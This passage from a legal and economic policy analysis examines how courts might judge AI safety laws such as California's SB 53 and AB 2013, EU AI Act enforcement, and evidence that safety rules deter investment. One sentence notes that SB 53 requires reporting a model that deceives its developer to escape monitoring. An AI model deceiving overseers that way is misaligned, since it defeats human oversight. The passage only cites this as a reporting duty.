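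California asked for the same leniency in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it defended a ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court refused and applied strict scrutiny because the ban depended on the games' content. The state's studies showed that violent games were correlated with aggression but did not show that the games caused it, and researchers had found similar effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons. Justice Scalia wrote that California "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, the state could lose because of the same uncertainty that protects the law under *Pike*.

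### Predictions about security threats

The Supreme Court has sometimes demanded much less proof when the government was trying to prevent violence. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, to resolve disputes peacefully through international law. A federal statute made this a crime. The government argued that the training could make the group look more legitimate and free up its resources for attacks.

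The Court upheld the statute as applied to this teaching by six votes to three, although it claimed to apply a demanding test. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that conclusions about such threats often rest on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". The government relied on congressional findings and a sworn statement from a State Department official. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that nobody had shown how teaching peaceful methods would help terrorists.

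A state could argue that biological weapons and large cyberattacks are the same kind of threat as the terrorism in *Holder*, and that waiting for proof would mean waiting for the first disaster. But Roberts deferred to Congress and the president because they conduct foreign policy and have access to secret intelligence, and California's legislature has neither that responsibility nor that access. The challenger could also point out that the current federal government opposes strict state AI laws, so federal officials, whose judgement counted in *Holder*, might testify against the state.

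This reasoning would help a federal AI law more than a state one. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, even if China had not yet done so. Congress could make a similar prediction about foreign governments stealing frontier models, but would find it harder to rely on *Holder* to justify rules about accidents that involve no enemy.

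### xAI's case against the training-data law

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop any generative AI system publicly available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it includes personal or copyrighted material. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, describes *X.AI v. Bonta* as one of the first major federal cases on whether a state can make AI companies disclose basic facts.

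xAI sued in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it until the case ended. To get one, a company has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that an injunction would be fair to both sides and serve the public interest. xAI made three claims:

- the law would destroy its trade secrets, and so take its property without compensation;
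- the law compelled it to speak;
- the law was too vague for a company to know what to publish.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026, though PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue. The company had posted a short summary the day after filing its case and did not want to disclose more, and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

xAI's trade-secret claim failed because the company had described its industry instead of itself. It argued that differences between datasets matter to competition, but never alleged that its own data was unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. It even conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bernal agreed that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had to identify the secret precisely enough to separate it from common knowledge in the field. The company could have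 asked to file such details under seal.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, according to Mondaq. xAI therefore needs to explain why its position is different, although the other two companies' compliance doesn't prove that xAI has no secrets to lose.

xAI came closer to winning on speech. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal reasoned that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. He applied *Central Hudson*, although he was tempted by the more lenient *Zauderer* test. He found it hard to believe that no customer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he thought evidence might later show that the summaries have little value or that the law demands more than it needs to. xAI had shown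 a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough.

That part of the order is open to criticism. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court said that the burdens of proof at this early stage "track the burdens at trial". At trial, California would have to justify a restriction on commercial speech, so the lack of evidence about the value of the summaries should arguably have counted against the state. The trade-secret ruling is easier to defend because xAI has to prove at every stage that it owns a secret.

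xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. It argues that the summaries are not commercial speech because they don't propose a sale, and because it has no economic motive to publish them. A brief supporting California, from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), answers that tobacco sellers have no economic motive to disclose health risks either. The brief also notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets, which makes the summary look a lot like a food label.

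The judges appeared sceptical of xAI at a hearing on November 18, reports Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

xAI also failed to show urgent harm in its Minnesota case, *X.AI v. Ellison*. Courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, but xAI's delay in suing made that hard to believe. AI Challenge Watch reports that in September 2026 the judge found no irreparable harm and refused an injunction without discussing whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. xAI appealed the same day.

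A developer that wanted to block SB 53 because it deters investment would need to be just as specific. It would have to identify a project it had delayed or an investor who had withdrawn, and show that the disclosure duty was the reason. Even that evidence would mainly help show harm. The First Amendment tests concern how a law affects speech, and a loss of investment doesn't by itself make a disclosure duty unconstitutional.

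### Facts and forecasts

Two recent Ninth Circuit decisions are the best guide to how SB 53 would fare in California. The first, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information to a state agency. The agency publishes most of it but generally has to withhold trade secrets, according to the court's opinions (Koh and Bea, 2025). According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, Part of the Appeal's commentary on the case, a duty to report to the government now faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if it compels a political or ideological statement.

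Oregon didn't have to prove that the reports would lower drug prices. It said it wanted to give buyers more information so they could negotiate from a stronger position. The court considered it "common sense" that collecting and publishing the information would help, according to Philomath News. A state therefore needs less evidence if it defines the harm as a lack of information. California could defend SB 53 by showing that officials and the public know too little about frontier models, which is much easier to document than the probability of a catastrophe.

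The court was stricter in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided 2–1 on November 9, 2026. The case concerned two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires companies with more than $500 million to publish reports on the financial risks climate change poses to them.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges treated disclosure of a company's direct emissions and those from the energy it buys as commercial speech, and that requirement survived intermediate scrutiny. Disclosure of emissions by suppliers and customers was too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech. California had no evidence that requiring it would reduce emissions, so that requirement probably fails strict scrutiny.

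The climate-risk reports probably fail too. Companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as subjective opinions on a politically contested subject. It also thought California could have used milder measures, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly.

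Neither precedent is secure. *Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, and The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have blocked even the requirement to disclose direct emissions. He thought such disclosures don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to review *Stolfi*. The Court makes only about a dozen such requests a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*).

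### SB 53's incident reports and safety frameworks

The incident reports are much easier to defend than the published frameworks. They go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services and mostly describe events that have already happened, such as someone stealing a model and causing injuries with it. Under *Stolfi*, a court would probably not apply strict scrutiny. California would need credible evidence that such incidents can occur, but it would not have to show that a catastrophe is likely. It would also need credible evidence that officials would otherwise miss some incidents and that early warning would help them respond.

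Some reports require judgement. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Honest engineers could disagree about whether it does, but their disagreement would be technical, and a confidential report to an emergency office doesn't make the company take a public position.

The framework is more vulnerable to legal challenge because a large developer has to publish it. It must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what precautions the company takes. A challenger would compare it to the climate-risk reports in *Sanchez*, since both involve predictions on a contested subject, organised around the state's idea of the danger.

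California has a good defense for much of the framework that SB 53 requires. The law lets each developer set its own risk thresholds and choose its own precautions, so the company describes what it does and doesn't have to endorse the legislature's fears. Parts of the framework are plainly factual, including who approves a model's release and how the company protects the model from theft. Business customers may want to know these things before they buy. The law also lets developers redact trade secrets, which would make a claim like xAI's harder to prove.

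A court might treat compelled facts differently from compelled opinions, as the Ninth Circuit did in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech and disinformation. It accepted that a company's existing policies could be commercial speech, but not its opinions on how to treat such controversial material. By analogy, California could probably require a developer to publish the safety tests it runs, but would find it harder to require the developer's opinion on how dangerous its models might become.

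If the framework duty did face strict scrutiny, a challenger could cite the confidential reports as a milder alternative and argue that developers should send their frameworks to the same office instead of publishing them. California would have to show that publication achieves something that confidential filing would not. It could argue that officials can't check every promise, and that outside researchers, customers and employees will notice some of the broken ones. To prove this, the state would need examples of public scrutiny making a developer change its practices. After *Brown*, a plausible theory would probably not be enough.

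Challenges to New York's and Illinois' laws would go to other appeals courts, which don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has upheld mandatory labels that warn buyers about mercury in light bulbs. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), it also accepted that a state may require disclosure of factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of a service. New York could cite these decisions to defend making a company publish the factual parts of its safety plan, but they offer less support for making it publish its forecast of a disaster.

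## What do European courts and impact assessors require?

A developer challenging a safety rule in the European Union would rely mainly on proportionality, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessive. If several measures would work, the authorities must choose the least onerous. But judges apply this test leniently when lawmakers make political, economic or social choices that involve complex assessments. According to the Court of Justice's *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), judges annul such a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, not merely because a better one was available.

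The precautionary principle also lets the authorities act before the science is settled, and it gives health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court describes how this principle fits with proportionality. The authorities identify a possible harm, have scientists assess the risk, and take protective measures if the risk is greater than society should accept. Precaution reduces the proof that the scientists must supply, and proportionality limits which measures the authorities can choose.

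How much risk society should accept is a political decision. The EU institutions may consider how severe a harm would be, whether it could be reversed and whether it might appear late. A small chance of an irreversible disaster could therefore justify a rule. But the institutions can't insist on zero risk or act on a purely hypothetical danger that no scientific evidence supports.

### An antibiotic ban against expert advice

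In 1998 the Council of the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only producer, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* and asked the Court of First Instance to suspend it until the case was decided. The court's president refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health, according to the court's press release (Court of First Instance, 1999).

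Pfizer had a strong scientific argument against the EU ban, because the EU's own committee on animal nutrition had examined the evidence from Denmark, which had already banned the drug, and found no immediate risk to public health there. The Court of First Instance (2002), now called the General Court, still upheld the EU ban. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the case, explains that the court required a risk assessment that considered "the degree of probability" of harm and how serious the harm would be. The court did not require conclusive evidence that the danger was real.

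The judges let the Council depart from the committee's conclusion because the Council had scientific reasons of comparable quality, drawn from parts of the committee's own report and from other expert reports on antibiotic resistance. The EU could similarly restrict an AI model even if some of its advisers thought the danger remote, but it would need evidence as good as theirs.

### Two pesticide cases with different results

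The EU had approved three neonicotinoid insecticides, made by Bayer and Syngenta, before studies in 2012 suggested that they harmed bees. Researchers in France fitted honeybees with radio tags and found that many failed to return to the hive after a non-lethal dose. In a British study, exposed bumblebee colonies grew more slowly and produced fewer queens.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) replied that the doses in these studies were probably higher than bees usually encounter in the field, and called for more research. The Commission, the EU's executive, gave EFSA about eight months to reassess the insecticides. EFSA then found that they posed high acute risks to bees on several crops, and that there were many gaps in the data. In May 2013 the Commission banned most outdoor uses on around 100 crops. Bayer and Syngenta sued, and Syngenta asked for at least €367.9 million in compensation.

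A company that wants the EU to approve a pesticide has to prove that the pesticide meets the safety conditions. When the Commission withdraws or restricts an approval early, it has to show that the pesticide no longer meets them. The General Court held that "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the pesticide still met the conditions was enough, even if the science remained unsettled. It upheld the restrictions in that case in full.

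Bayer appealed and lost again in 2021. The Court of Justice held that once the Commission had raised reasonable doubt, the company had to prove that its product met the conditions. The Commission did not need an exhaustive risk assessment or have to wait for studies that might have changed its conclusion.

The courts let the Commission act even though nobody knew how many bees a colony could safely lose. The law protected bee colonies, and the companies complained that the data showed a risk only to individual bees. The Commission thought that losing more than 3.5% of a colony's bees was no longer negligible. Bayer pointed to draft guidance that set the limit at 7%, and a study by Syngenta's employees put it above 20%.

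The companies also complained that the Commission had not assessed the impact of its restrictions. The Commission had promised in a 2000 communication to compare the consequences of acting and not acting whenever it relied on precaution. The General Court held that this required neither a formal report nor precise figures, because the precautionary principle is needed only when the consequences cannot all be calculated. The judges accepted that the Commission had considered the economic effects because it produced an internal note with an annex summarising an industry-funded study of the likely losses to farming and jobs.

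The court was also lenient with the Commission about what farmers might use instead. It accepted that some would switch to other pesticides, but the companies had no good evidence that this would harm bees more. Several countries had already suspended some uses of the insecticides without reporting any damage to farming or the environment. Syngenta fairly objected that "if one does not look one will not find", but the court let the Commission treat the lack of reports as a sign that any damage was insignificant.

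On the same day, the Commission lost most of *BASF Agro v Commission*, a case about its restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil. The court annulled the restrictions on use because the Commission had breached the precautionary principle by imposing them without first assessing the possible consequences of acting and of not acting (General Court press release, 2018). A ban on selling treated seeds survived only because BASF didn't sell such seeds and so had no right to challenge it.

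The Commission therefore needs some economic analysis to defend a precautionary measure, but not much. It has to do this analysis before it acts, since a study commissioned after a company sues would come too late.

### Gun control without an impact assessment

In November 2015, five days after the terrorist attacks in Paris, the Commission proposed tighter EU rules on firearms. The Parliament and the Council adopted them in 2017, banning some semi-automatic weapons for most civilians. According to EU Law Analysis (2020), a legal blog, the Commission did not have time for a careful impact assessment and relied on an earlier evaluation of the existing law.

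The Czech Republic argued that the lawmakers couldn't know whether the new rules were proportionate. In the previous ten years, it had recorded only one offence, an unintentional one, with a weapon of the newly banned types. The Commission's evaluation had also found no case of criminals using semi-automatic weapons converted to automatic fire, one of the dangers the law was meant to address.

The Court of Justice dismissed the case. It agreed that the institutions should normally prepare an impact assessment for legislation with significant economic, environmental or social effects. But it held that skipping one doesn't breach proportionality if special circumstances require it and the lawmakers have enough other information. The Commission had two evaluations of the old law and nine further studies. The Court found that the Czech figures, from a single country, did not show that the rules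 were manifestly inappropriate for the EU as a whole.

EU lawmakers still have to show more than the US Congress did in *Beach*, where the Supreme Court accepted justifications that legislators may never have considered. In the firearms case, the Court of Justice said that the institutions must be able to produce the basic facts behind their choice and show that they took all relevant circumstances into account. They must also examine whether the aim justifies even substantial losses for some companies. A court might therefore uphold an AI law even if it caused a large fall in investment, but lawmakers would have to consider that possibility.

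### Legislation and Commission decisions

Courts require more of the Commission when it uses a power granted by legislation than of the Parliament and the Council when they pass a law.

| | Law passed by the Parliament and the Council | Measure taken by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal conditions | The EU treaties and fundamental rights | Also every condition in the law that grants the power |
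| Evidence of danger | Basic facts that support the choice | For a precautionary measure, a scientific assessment by experts, which can leave gaps |
| Consequences | Normally an impact assessment, or enough other information if there are special reasons to skip it | An examination of acting and not acting, which need not be a formal report |

Judges still defer to the Commission a lot. In Bayer's case, the General Court asked whether the pesticide restrictions were manifestly inappropriate, the same test the Court of Justice applied to the gun law. Judges also accept the Commission's assessment of complex facts unless the challenger's evidence makes it implausible. The Commission is most likely to lose when it has ignored a legal condition or skipped a procedural step.

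### What the AI Act's authors counted

The Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks these assessments, had rejected the first draft. The published version compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI systems. The Commission chose mandatory rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and voluntary codes of conduct for less risky ones.

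The economists estimated that the supplier of a high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. Together, these costs are about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A business using the system might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. Across the economy, the requirements would cost suppliers €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

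The assessment described the benefits, including greater safety, better protection of fundamental rights and more trust in AI, but did not put a money value on them. Readers could therefore compare the options but could not calculate whether any of them was worth its cost. Critics used the cost estimates to claim that the act would cut AI investment in Europe by a fifth.

None of these figures measures what the act costs a frontier developer. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and other systems (Frontier Economics, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, 2023). It had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to its draft in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. In December 2023, negotiators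 agreed on the current rules, which include extra duties for models that pose systemic risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

Apparently nobody published an impact assessment of these later duties. An agreement between the EU institutions lets the Parliament and the Council decide whether their own major amendments need one. The rules that matter most to frontier developers therefore received less economic analysis than the rules for recruitment software.

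This gap probably wouldn't be enough to overturn the duties. A developer can no longer challenge the act directly, since the deadline passed in 2024, but if it contests a Commission decision based on the duties, it could argue that they are invalid. The institutions would reply that they had assessed the original proposal and then had to respond when the technology changed during negotiations. The firearms ruling supports them, although it requires them to show that they had enough information. They would need to explain why 10^25 operations was a sensible threshold, and what they knew about the burden on companies whose models exceed it.

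### The record needed to restrict a model

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model from the market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

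The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The article doesn't repeat this condition for a restriction or withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Judges would probably still require at least as much evidence for these harsher steps, since under the principle of proportionality a more severe measure needs a stronger justification.

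If the Commission wanted to withdraw a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon, it would be wise to prepare the following:

- test results for that model, or close evidence from similar ones, with an expert assessment of how likely and how serious the harm is;
- an explanation of why stronger safeguards, limited access or binding promises from the developer would not be enough;
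- a comparison of the consequences of withdrawing the model and of leaving it available, including losses to businesses that use it and any likely effect on investment;
- the developer's response and the Commission's answer to its main objections.

The Commission's 2000 communication allows experts to describe the probability in words instead of giving a number, and words are likely to be all they can honestly offer. But a report would repeat the mistake US regulators made with MetLife if it explained how deadly an engineered virus would be without considering whether this model made the virus's release more likely.

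The bee studies also suggest how judges might treat laboratory tests of AI models. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do, much as the researchers gave bees higher doses than they usually met in the field. The bee results could justify a new risk assessment, but EFSA thought they were not enough for firm conclusions about effects in the field. Similarly, the Commission could investigate an AI model because of a test without safeguards. To justify a withdrawal, it would also need evidence about the model as people can use it, including how easily they can get round the safeguards.

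The pesticide cases help the Commission less on the burden of proof. Pesticide makers must prove that their products meet safety conditions before selling them, so it made sense to return the burden to Bayer once there was reasonable doubt. The AI Act doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. They have to assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Commission would normally have to prove that the conditions for withdrawing a model were met. But if the Commission raised serious doubts and the developer refused to supply the missing information, judges would probably have little sympathy for the developer.

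The Commission could still act quickly. In the pesticide case, the General Court recognised that a fast assessment might leave the authorities worried about risks that didn't exist, and accepted this so that they could act in time. The AI Act gives a developer at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases. A developer could ask the General Court to suspend the measure, but lost revenue alone would probably not be enough. Pfizer's request failed even though it was the only producer of the banned antibiotic.

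### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has also relaxed parts of the AI Act without a full impact assessment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to delay the duties for high-risk systems. It argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply on time because the technical standards weren't ready and some countries hadn't appointed authorities to enforce the rules. Without standards, each company would have to work out for itself what the law required, which would raise its costs.

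The Commission published a staff working document instead of an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were targeted and urgent. It estimated that its wider package of digital reforms would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure does not include any investment the reforms might attract, and the Commission did not calculate how much harm people might suffer while the high-risk duties were delayed.

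The National Law Review reports that the amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties will now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The proposal left the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models largely unchanged.

The law would probably survive a challenge. The missing standards were a documented problem, and a deadline only months away is the sort of special circumstance that the Court of Justice accepted in the firearms case. EU judges have also held that authorities can relax a precautionary measure without proving that there is no risk. Making law this way may still be bad practice. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared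 several other proposals it considered urgent, including one to cut companies' sustainability reporting.

The justification for the delay was better than a general claim that regulation drives investors away, because anyone could check whether the standards existed. But it only supports waiting until the standards are ready, and doesn't show that the duties themselves cost too much.

### The UK's attempt to model the effects

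The UK government commissioned economic research before deciding whether to pass an AI law. The consultancy Frontier Economics compared two hypothetical regulatory systems with a baseline of no new AI rules. One had a central AI regulator. In the other, existing regulators, such as those for finance or medicine, changed their rules to deal with AI.

The economists modelled four effects on AI businesses: bans on certain products, compliance costs, changes in customers' trust, and changes in investment caused by market uncertainty. They also included costs to the government and to other companies that build AI for internal use. They expected bans to reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. If regulation made customers trust AI more, extra sales could offset some of the losses, but the economists had little data on this and called the finding indicative.

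Even the size of the AI market, the baseline for the estimates, was uncertain. One source in the study put worldwide revenue from AI software at $14.7 billion in 2019, while another put total spending on AI at $50 billion a year later. The two measured different things, and analysts didn't agree on what counted as AI. For the UK, the study cites a forecast that the market would grow from £16.7 billion in 2020 to £30 billion in 2025 and as much as £82.5 billion by 2040. A forecast of the cost of regulation in 2040 depends heavily on the starting point and growth rate the economists choose.

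The study discussed harms such as discrimination and social manipulation but did not estimate how much harm regulation would prevent, and it warned readers not to look at the numbers alone. It also left out the effect of regulation on AI research and development, and warned that the total impact might be larger than its estimates. Research is a frontier developer's most important investment, so the study offers little evidence on whether safety rules would drive such companies away.

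In March 2023 the government decided against a new AI law and asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles. The study can't show that this was the right choice, because almost all the effects it quantified were costs to the AI industry.

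## How strong is the evidence that safety rules deter investment?

Like the UK study, most research on regulation and investment provides little evidence about frontier developers. Economists have measured how other rules affected start-ups, app developers and medium-sized companies, but hardly anyone has measured how a safety rule affects the few companies that train frontier models. The best-known estimates in the AI debate depend heavily on their assumptions.

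### Lost, delayed, moved or shifted

Suppose a developer plans a $10 billion data centre and its state then passes a safety rule. People who say that the rule deters investment could mean any of the following:

| What happens to the project | National investment | What the country loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lost: nobody builds it | Falls by $10 billion | Everything the project would have produced, minus its costs and harms |
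| Delayed: the developer builds it two years later | Falls now and recovers later | Two years of use |
| Moved to another state | Stays the same | Little, unless the new site is worse |
| Moved abroad | Falls by $10 billion | Jobs, tax revenue and some control over the risk |
| Shifted: a rival builds something similar | Stays roughly the same | The difference in quality between the two projects |

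A rule could also slow a developer's progress without changing its total investment if it made the developer move computing power from building stronger models to safety research.

Economists often compare a regulated place with an unregulated one, and this can exaggerate the loss when money moves between them. If $1 billion moves from Europe to the United States, European investment falls by $1 billion and American investment rises by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by $2 billion even though the world total is unchanged.

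Moving a project abroad can also defeat the purpose of the rule, because a dangerous AI model can still harm people in the country its developer left. This differs from a factory's local pollution, which moves abroad with the factory.

### What a cancelled project costs society

When a safety rule stops a project, society loses the value of what the project would have produced, minus the resources it would have used and the harm it would have caused. The fall in investment measures only the spending that didn't happen. For example, a hypothetical project would cost $10 billion, provide services worth $13 billion and cause $1 billion of expected harm to other people. Cancelling it would cost society $2 billion, and delaying it by a year would cost about $130 million at a 7% discount rate. If the expected harm were $4 billion, cancelling the project would leave society $1 billion better off.

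When a developer decides how much to invest, it leaves out most of the harm to strangers, which pushes it to invest too much. It also leaves out the value of the ideas that other companies learn from it, which pushes it to invest too little. Nobody knows which effect is larger for frontier AI.

Compliance costs are a poor measure too. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) distinguish them from opportunity costs, the extra return a company would have earned by putting the same resources to their best use. They argue that opportunity costs may be much larger over time because growth compounds. This is plausible for a company whose best engineers have to spend months complying with a rule, but opportunity costs are much harder to observe.

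Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides a growing supply of computing power among stronger models, safety research and paying customers. He measures the effect of each safety policy by the services that customers lose rather than by dollars of investment. Slowing research reduces those services because customers wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that researchers release when they finish.

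A delay would cause a large loss if customers could use all of that computing power immediately, but a much smaller one if most of it were unsuitable for them. In Gan's baseline, if customers would get less than 63.5% of the total once the research was finished, society loses less by taking extra computing power for safety from research than by taking it from customers, for the same reduction in risk. The exact figure depends on his assumptions about a period of very rapid AI progress, but the model still shows why two rules that reduce research by the same amount could cause very different losses to society.

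### Studies of privacy rules and French labour law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data, took effect in May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman (2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. They used American start-ups to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. Relative to the United States, the number of deals per week in the EU fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

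This is fairly strong evidence that GDPR reduced investment in European start-ups at first. But the data ended only months after the law took effect, so investors may just have been waiting to see how regulators enforced it. The comparison would exaggerate the loss if some of the money went to American start-ups instead. On the other hand, American companies with European customers also had to comply, which would make the measured effect too small.

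In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that GDPR reduced long-run consumer surplus, the value that users get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third.

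Their study comes closer to measuring a social cost than the study of venture deals, because it estimates what the missing apps would have been worth to users. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that prevents many launches also prevents some future hits. But the economists did not subtract the value of better privacy. They also had no equivalent store unaffected by GDPR for comparison, and Google tightened its own technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

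A French company that reaches 50 employees has to follow extra labour rules, such as setting up a works council. For *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen matched company records with patents and found that the share of companies that innovated dropped just below this threshold. When demand for their exports grew, companies just below the threshold also increased their innovation less than others did, which makes sense if they wanted to avoid reaching 50 employees.

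The economists put these results into a model of the French economy. In the model, the rules had about the same effect as a 2.5% tax on profits, reduced total innovation by about 5.4%, and made people as much worse off as a 2.2% cut in consumption would. The drop near the threshold is visible in the data, but the national figures depend on the model. The rules deterred incremental improvements but did not seem to deter more radical inventions.

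### Do the results apply to frontier developers?

The GDPR studies mostly concern small businesses, and a disclosure rule costs small and large businesses about the same amount. If complying cost $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, and a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold would spend 1%. Anthropic had about $35 billion in revenue in the year to September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it would spend about 0.014%. It would therefore be unreasonable to apply a 17.6% drop in start-up deals to Anthropic.

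The French study is more relevant to companies approaching a threshold, although few of them would give up sales above $500 million to avoid publishing a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold might have a stronger effect, because a company could stay below it by investing less. The threshold makes no difference to companies that already spend many times that amount.

A stricter rule could have a large effect even on the richest developers. Nuclear power may be a better comparison here, since it also involves a few very expensive projects and rare disasters. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that when a nuclear plant is built, special quality requirements make up 41% of the steel bill and 23% of the concrete bill. A licence that delayed every new AI model could similarly make each project much more expensive. SB 53 imposes no such requirement, so the nuclear figures are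 little help in estimating its costs.

AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to test models, write reports and monitor incidents with little human help. That would reduce the cost of complying with disclosure rules, but not the cost of waiting for a licence.

Economists can't easily do a better study of frontier developers. Jia, Jin and Wagman had many deals to compare, but only about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. If one of those companies cut its spending, the cause could be the law, a disappointing model or a shortage of chips.

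### The AI Act and the missing fifth of investment

The claim that the AI Act would reduce AI investment in Europe by almost 20% comes from *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of a think tank that receives money from technology companies. Mueller also estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. He calculated that it could cost a small business using a high-risk system up to €400,000, or 40% of its profits if it had €10 million in sales and a 10% profit margin.

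His estimates relied on a study for the Commission, which had calculated that compliance could add about 17% to the cost of an AI system. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung of CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped to write the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They explained that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were not already meeting any of the act's requirements. The largest item in the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which many companies already had.

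The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If these systems accounted for 10% of AI spending, a 17% increase in their cost would add 1.7% to the total. Higher costs also don't necessarily reduce investment. If every system cost 17% more, a company with a fixed budget would have to buy about 14.5% less AI, but one that valued its AI highly might pay the extra.

CEPS therefore made the stronger argument about costs, but investors may react to what they think a law requires. The FII Institute, a foundation that runs an investment conference in Saudi Arabia, cites a study in which nearly a third of European AI start-ups thought the act's stricter rules covered them. Even if they were wrong, their mistake could have discouraged investors.

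The institute also cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies. Nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delays in launching products, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. The survey relies on companies' own accounts and has no comparison group. The UK has no general AI law, so British developers' answers must partly reflect other rules or the demands of selling in Europe. Late launches can harm customers, but they don't show that companies cancelled investments.

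Neither Mueller nor CEPS estimated the cost of the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

### CCIA's $600 billion

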